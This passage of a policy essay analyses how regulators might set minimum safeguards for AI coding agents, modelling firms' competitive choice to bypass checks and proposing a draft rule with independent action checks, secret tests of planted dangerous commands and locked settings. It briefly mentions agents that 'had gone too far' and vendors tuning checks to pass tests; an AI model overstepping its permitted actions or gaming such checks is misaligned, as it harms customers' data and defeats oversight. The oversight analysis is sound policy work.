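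Most AI safety settings avoid this problem because they don't involve a choice between victims. A sandbox that keeps a coding agent away from a client's database reduces the risk of an accident without increasing the risk to anyone else.

### Choosing the level

Many settings have more than two positions. A firm might let its agent take a tenth of its actions without a check, or half, or all of them. Let *a* be a user's aggressiveness, from 0 to 1. In a market with many users, each earns

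ra + t(a − average) − ha²/2 − e × average,

where "average" is the average aggressiveness in the market. The real gain grows in proportion to *a*. The transfer depends on being more aggressive than the others. The user's own expected loss grows faster than *a*, because a sensible user drops the least useful checks first and the most useful ones last. The spillover harm depends on how aggressive everyone is.

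Suppose r = 2, t = 3, h = 10 and e = 1. A user who raises *a* slightly gains r + t and loses ha per unit of increase, so each user chooses *a* = (r + t)/h = 0.5. When all users do this, no user wins business from another, and each earns 1 − 1.25 − 0.5 = −0.75. If all users changed *a* together, the transfers would cancel, and the best common level would be (r − e)/h = 0.1, where each would earn 0.05.

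| Cap on *a* | Each user earns | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (users choose 0.5) | −0.75 | 0% |
| 0.4 | −0.40 | 44% |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0 (a ban) | 0 | 94% |

A cap at 0.3 covers only half the distance from 0.5 to the joint best, but it recovers three quarters of the loss because the most aggressive steps do the most damage. A regulator who can't tell whether the right level is 0.1 or 0.2 can therefore start with a loose cap and still get most of the benefit.

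Misjudging the real gain is more dangerous. If *r* were 6 instead of 2, users would choose 0.9 and earn 0.45 each, although they would do best jointly at 0.5, earning 1.25 each. A cap at 0.1 would leave them with 0.45, no better than with no rule, and a ban would leave them with nothing.

A charge on aggressiveness can replace the cap. With the original figures, a charge of 4 per unit of *a* equals t + e, the harm each unit does to the other users, and leads each user to choose 0.1. Each user then pays 0.4. They end up with 0.05 if the government returns the money in equal shares and −0.35 if it keeps the money, which is still better than −0.75.

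The cap and the charge perform differently when conditions change. Suppose safer technology cuts *h* from 10 to 4. Without a rule, users then raise their aggressiveness to 1 and earn −1 each, less than before the improvement, because the added risk increases their own accident losses from 1.25 to 2. The joint best is now 0.25. The charge of 4 still leads users there unchanged, while the old cap of 0.1 is too strict. If instead competition intensifies and *t* rises to 5, the charge lets aggressiveness rise to 0.3, while the cap is still exactly right.

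A charge suits a regulator who knows how strong the rivalry is but not how dangerous the technology is, and a cap suits one in the opposite position. For AI agents, neither the rivalry nor the danger is well known. A cap is easier to enforce, because an inspector only needs to check whether a firm has exceeded it, whereas a charge requires measuring every firm's aggressiveness.

### A setting, a process or a result

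A regulator can write the floor as a rule about settings, such as a ban on bypass mode. Such a rule is easy to understand and to check in a log. But vendors redesign their modes every few months, and the rule works only if the regulator is right about which setting is safer.

A process rule requires firms to follow certain steps, such as training reviewers or assessing each new use of AI. The same rule can cover very different kinds of firm, but a firm can complete every step and still have a poor safeguard.

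A result rule leaves the method open and sets a standard for how well it must work. Accident rates are a bad standard for a single firm, because serious accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate. Tests with planted dangerous commands show much sooner how well a method works. The regulator has to keep the commands secret and replace them often, or vendors will build checks that catch little besides the test commands.

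A law requiring a person to approve every action could lock in the weaker safeguard, since Anthropic's automatic check stopped many more dangerous commands than its paid reviewers did. Vendors would have less reason to improve automatic checks, and regulators would have few firms to study to learn how well those checks work. Some safety mechanisms, such as one that shuts off a failing machine, also have to act before anyone could give approval.

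The simplest protection against lock-in is to let a firm use any check that performs at least as well as the required one in the same test. Firms could still use human approval wherever it passes that test.

### Whom to bind

A rule for vendors reaches all their customers at once, and there are few vendors to inspect. However, a vendor often can't tell whether its agent is working on a live database or a harmless copy. A firm can also avoid the vendor by building its own agent from an open model.

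The user knows what the agent is connected to and decides how it runs. But there may be thousands of users, and a small firm may have nobody who understands the rule.

When every user has to pass through the same marketplace or platform, a rule can bind whoever controls access. The American market access rule bound brokers, and Meta's adjustments to housing ads apply to every housing advertiser. For coding agents, the nearest equivalent is the cloud company that hosts a client's live system. It can refuse a connection from an agent that doesn't meet the rule, but it can't see how carefully a firm's engineers review the agent's work. A good rule can make each party responsible for what it can observe and control.

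### Exemptions, audits, penalties and review dates

An exemption affects the users who don't receive it. Suppose 20% of users in the model are exempt and choose 0.5, while a cap holds the rest at 0.1. The exempt users earn 0.53 each and the others earn −0.27. Everyone is still better off than without the rule, but the gap of 0.80 gives users a reason to seek an exemption.

Users who gain much more from an aggressive setting should get a separate, looser cap rather than an exemption. In the model, the whole market does best if a user with r = 6 chooses 0.5, but if the regulator exempts that user, it will choose 0.9 to take business from its rivals.

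The penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, has to exceed what a firm gains by cheating. When every other firm's setting is 0.1, a firm that moves to 0.5 gains 0.80. If auditors catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to be more than 8, which many small firms couldn't pay. More frequent audits allow a smaller penalty, and locked settings with automatic logs make frequent audits affordable.

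A floor also needs to expire on a set date unless the regulator renews it. Otherwise a cap set for h = 10 would still be in force when h is 4. When reviewing the floor, the regulator shouldn't assume that safer technology makes it unnecessary, because in that example users without a rule are worse off after the improvement than before it.

### What the law requires of AI users now

The European Union's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, lending and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of these systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have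 reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

The Act requires human oversight, but not human approval of every action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system, override it and bring it to a safe stop. The provider must also design the system so that they can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people work. For example, a provider that warns an engineer about automation bias still can't stop the engineer's employer from sending 200 requests a day.

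None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start most of them on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates, which depend on whether the system is high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

| Law | Main duties of users | Applies from |
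|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: AI literacy | Support staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025, relaxed on 27 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act: transparency | Tell people about certain uses and label some AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Oversight, monitoring and logs | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk regulated products | Oversight, monitoring and logs | 2 August 2028 |
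| US rules for federal agencies | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and oversight of high-impact uses | 3 April 2026 |
| Colorado | Notice, explanation and human review of some decisions | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Notice, opt-out and access to information | 1 January 2027 |
| UK data protection law | Information, human intervention and a right to contest some decisions | February 2026 |

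The postponement came with a generous exemption for older systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets a vendor that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rewards vendors for launching early and not changing the design much. Public authorities get no permanent exemption, but they and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

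In the United States, the nearest rules for private firms are state laws. Colorado's new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Deployers must notify people, describe the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision and offer human review on request (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). A pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law from taking effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

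Colorado's penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, however, if a violation can be fixed, the state's attorney general must give the offender 60 days to fix it before taking legal action. A firm that expects this warning may lose almost nothing by putting off compliance until someone complains.

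California's rules apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision about a resident without real human involvement. Mayer Brown (2026) lists the duties in the table above and advises firms to record how much people take part in each decision, since this determines whether the rules apply.

Britain has no general AI law. The nearest equivalent is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended data protection law. Under the amended law, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell the person, let them challenge the decision and provide human intervention if they ask.

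Most of these laws protect people from unfair or unexplained decisions. A software firm's agent that edits a shop's live database usually makes no decision about a job or a loan, so these laws mostly don't cover its permission mode. Liability law and contracts still apply after an accident, and financial firms have their own rules.

### How floors fail and how to notice

Firms can evade a floor by arguing that it doesn't cover them. US federal agencies had to bring high-impact AI uses up to a minimum standard by 3 April 2026 or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the new label may well have been correct. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the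 paperwork for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.

To detect evasion, a regulator can count the uses that change category shortly before a deadline and check whether the use itself changed. Retiring a system is a success if people stop using it, but not if the same staff then do the same work with an unlisted one.

Token compliance means meeting the wording of a rule without providing the intended protection. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, but NASA's own inventory listed monitoring as still in development and an independent review as incomplete. Firms would have even more reason to settle for token compliance, because they compete for customers and federal agencies don't.

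Because a business can avoid California's rules by adding a human reviewer, it has an incentive to add one in name only. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An auditor can check all three by planting a few bad recommendations and recording how many the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation within seconds is probably not evaluating them.

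Firms may also move away. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies worried that Colorado's original AI law would make firms avoid doing business there. That law never took effect, so the worry was never tested. Announcements about leaving are weak evidence because firms make them to influence the rule. It would be better evidence if work for local clients moved to suppliers outside the territory faster than it did in similar industries that the rule doesn't cover.

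A rule can reduce relocation by applying wherever the harm would occur. The EU AI Act already covers providers that sell systems in the Union, wherever they are located, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A firm that moved its office abroad would still be covered unless it gave up its European customers.

Rules with fixed costs favour large firms. An audit that costs $50,000 takes 5% of the revenue of a firm with sales of $1 million, but 0.05% for a firm a hundred times larger. The EU gives small firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, and has extended both to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and meet certain financial limits. These measures lower the cost of complying but do not exempt smaller firms from the safety requirement.

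If a floor is driving small firms out, they will close or merge more often than small firms in similar markets without one, and fewer new ones will start. A cluster of firms just below a size limit would suggest that they are staying small to keep their exemption. Large firms' strong support for a floor also deserves scrutiny, especially if they already meet it.

Finally, the minimum can become the norm. A firm that used to be more careful than the rule requires may relax to the legal limit because its managers now regard that level as officially safe. Finding many firms at the limit doesn't prove this has happened, since an effective rule also makes aggressive firms tighten their settings to that level. The regulator has to track whether individual firms that were more cautious before the rule have since loosened their settings. Keeping a voluntary certificate for firms that exceed the minimum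 could give them a reason to stay more cautious.

### A draft rule for coding agents

Nobody has shown that software firms are in a prisoner's dilemma over permission modes. For now, the best reason for a rule is the harm to people outside the market, such as a shop's customers, who can lose their data without knowing that an agent had access to it. A rule for agents that can change live systems might read as follows.

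1. **Scope.** The rule covers any firm whose AI agent can change a system that customers in this country use or that holds their data, wherever the firm is located. It doesn't cover agents that work only on copies without personal data.
2. **Check.** Before an agent deletes data, changes access rights or sends data out of the system, a check independent of the agent must approve the action. A person, a program or both may carry out the check.
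3. **Test.** The check must stop at least 340 of 400 dangerous actions in a secret test set by the regulator. The regulator also publishes how many harmless actions the check blocks.
4. **Vendors and hosts.** Vendors must offer a lock on these settings that a firm's staff can't override. Cloud companies must refuse connections to live systems from agents that don't have an approved lock.
5. **Records.** Firms must keep a log of the agent's actions and the check's decisions for six months.
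6. **Emergencies.** If a live system has already failed, a named engineer may suspend the check for up to four hours and must report this within a week.
7. **Penalties.** A firm that breaks the rule pays at least ten times what it gained. A repeat offender also loses its agents' access to live systems.
8. **Expiry.** The rule ends after two years unless the regulator publishes its results and renews it.

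The second clause covers only three kinds of action because checking every action would bring back the volume of requests that made reviewers careless. An agent could still read files, write code and run tests without interruption. The regulator would need to add to the list if other actions, such as overloading a server shared with other firms, started to cause serious accidents.

With 400 test actions, a check that really stops 89% of dangerous actions would pass more than 99% of the time, and one that stops 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. Vendors would submit each version of an automatic check once, so a small firm could use an approved one without paying for its own test. A firm that relied on people to check actions would have to test them during ordinary work. Anthropic's reviewers and the participants in Yan's experiment would all have failed by a wide margin.

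The choice of test matters as much as the pass mark. Anthropic's automatic check would pass a test made of planted commands, but it would probably fail one made of real cases in which an agent had gone too far, since it stopped only 83% of those. A regulator should use both kinds of test and should not let any vendor write the questions. It should also try the test on several vendors' checks before setting the pass mark, because a mark that only one product can reach would give its vendor a monopoly.

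Firms are most likely to evade the floor through the emergency clause. A firm that is late on a contract could declare an emergency every week, so the regulator should compare how often firms use the clause with how often their systems fail. If firms declare emergencies more often on work for contested clients than on internal systems, they are probably using the clause to compete.

The penalty is large because auditors may not catch a violation. If a firm gains $50,000 a year by running its agents unchecked and expects auditors to catch it one year in ten, only a penalty of more than $500,000 will deter it. Some firms couldn't pay that, so the draft also lets the regulator cut off their agents' access.

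Before the two years are up, the regulator should ask the firms that used bypass mode before the rule whether they want to keep the rule. If most say yes, that would be the first good evidence that competition had kept them using a setting they would rather have given up. If most say no and accidents among their clients haven't fallen, the regulator should let the rule expire.
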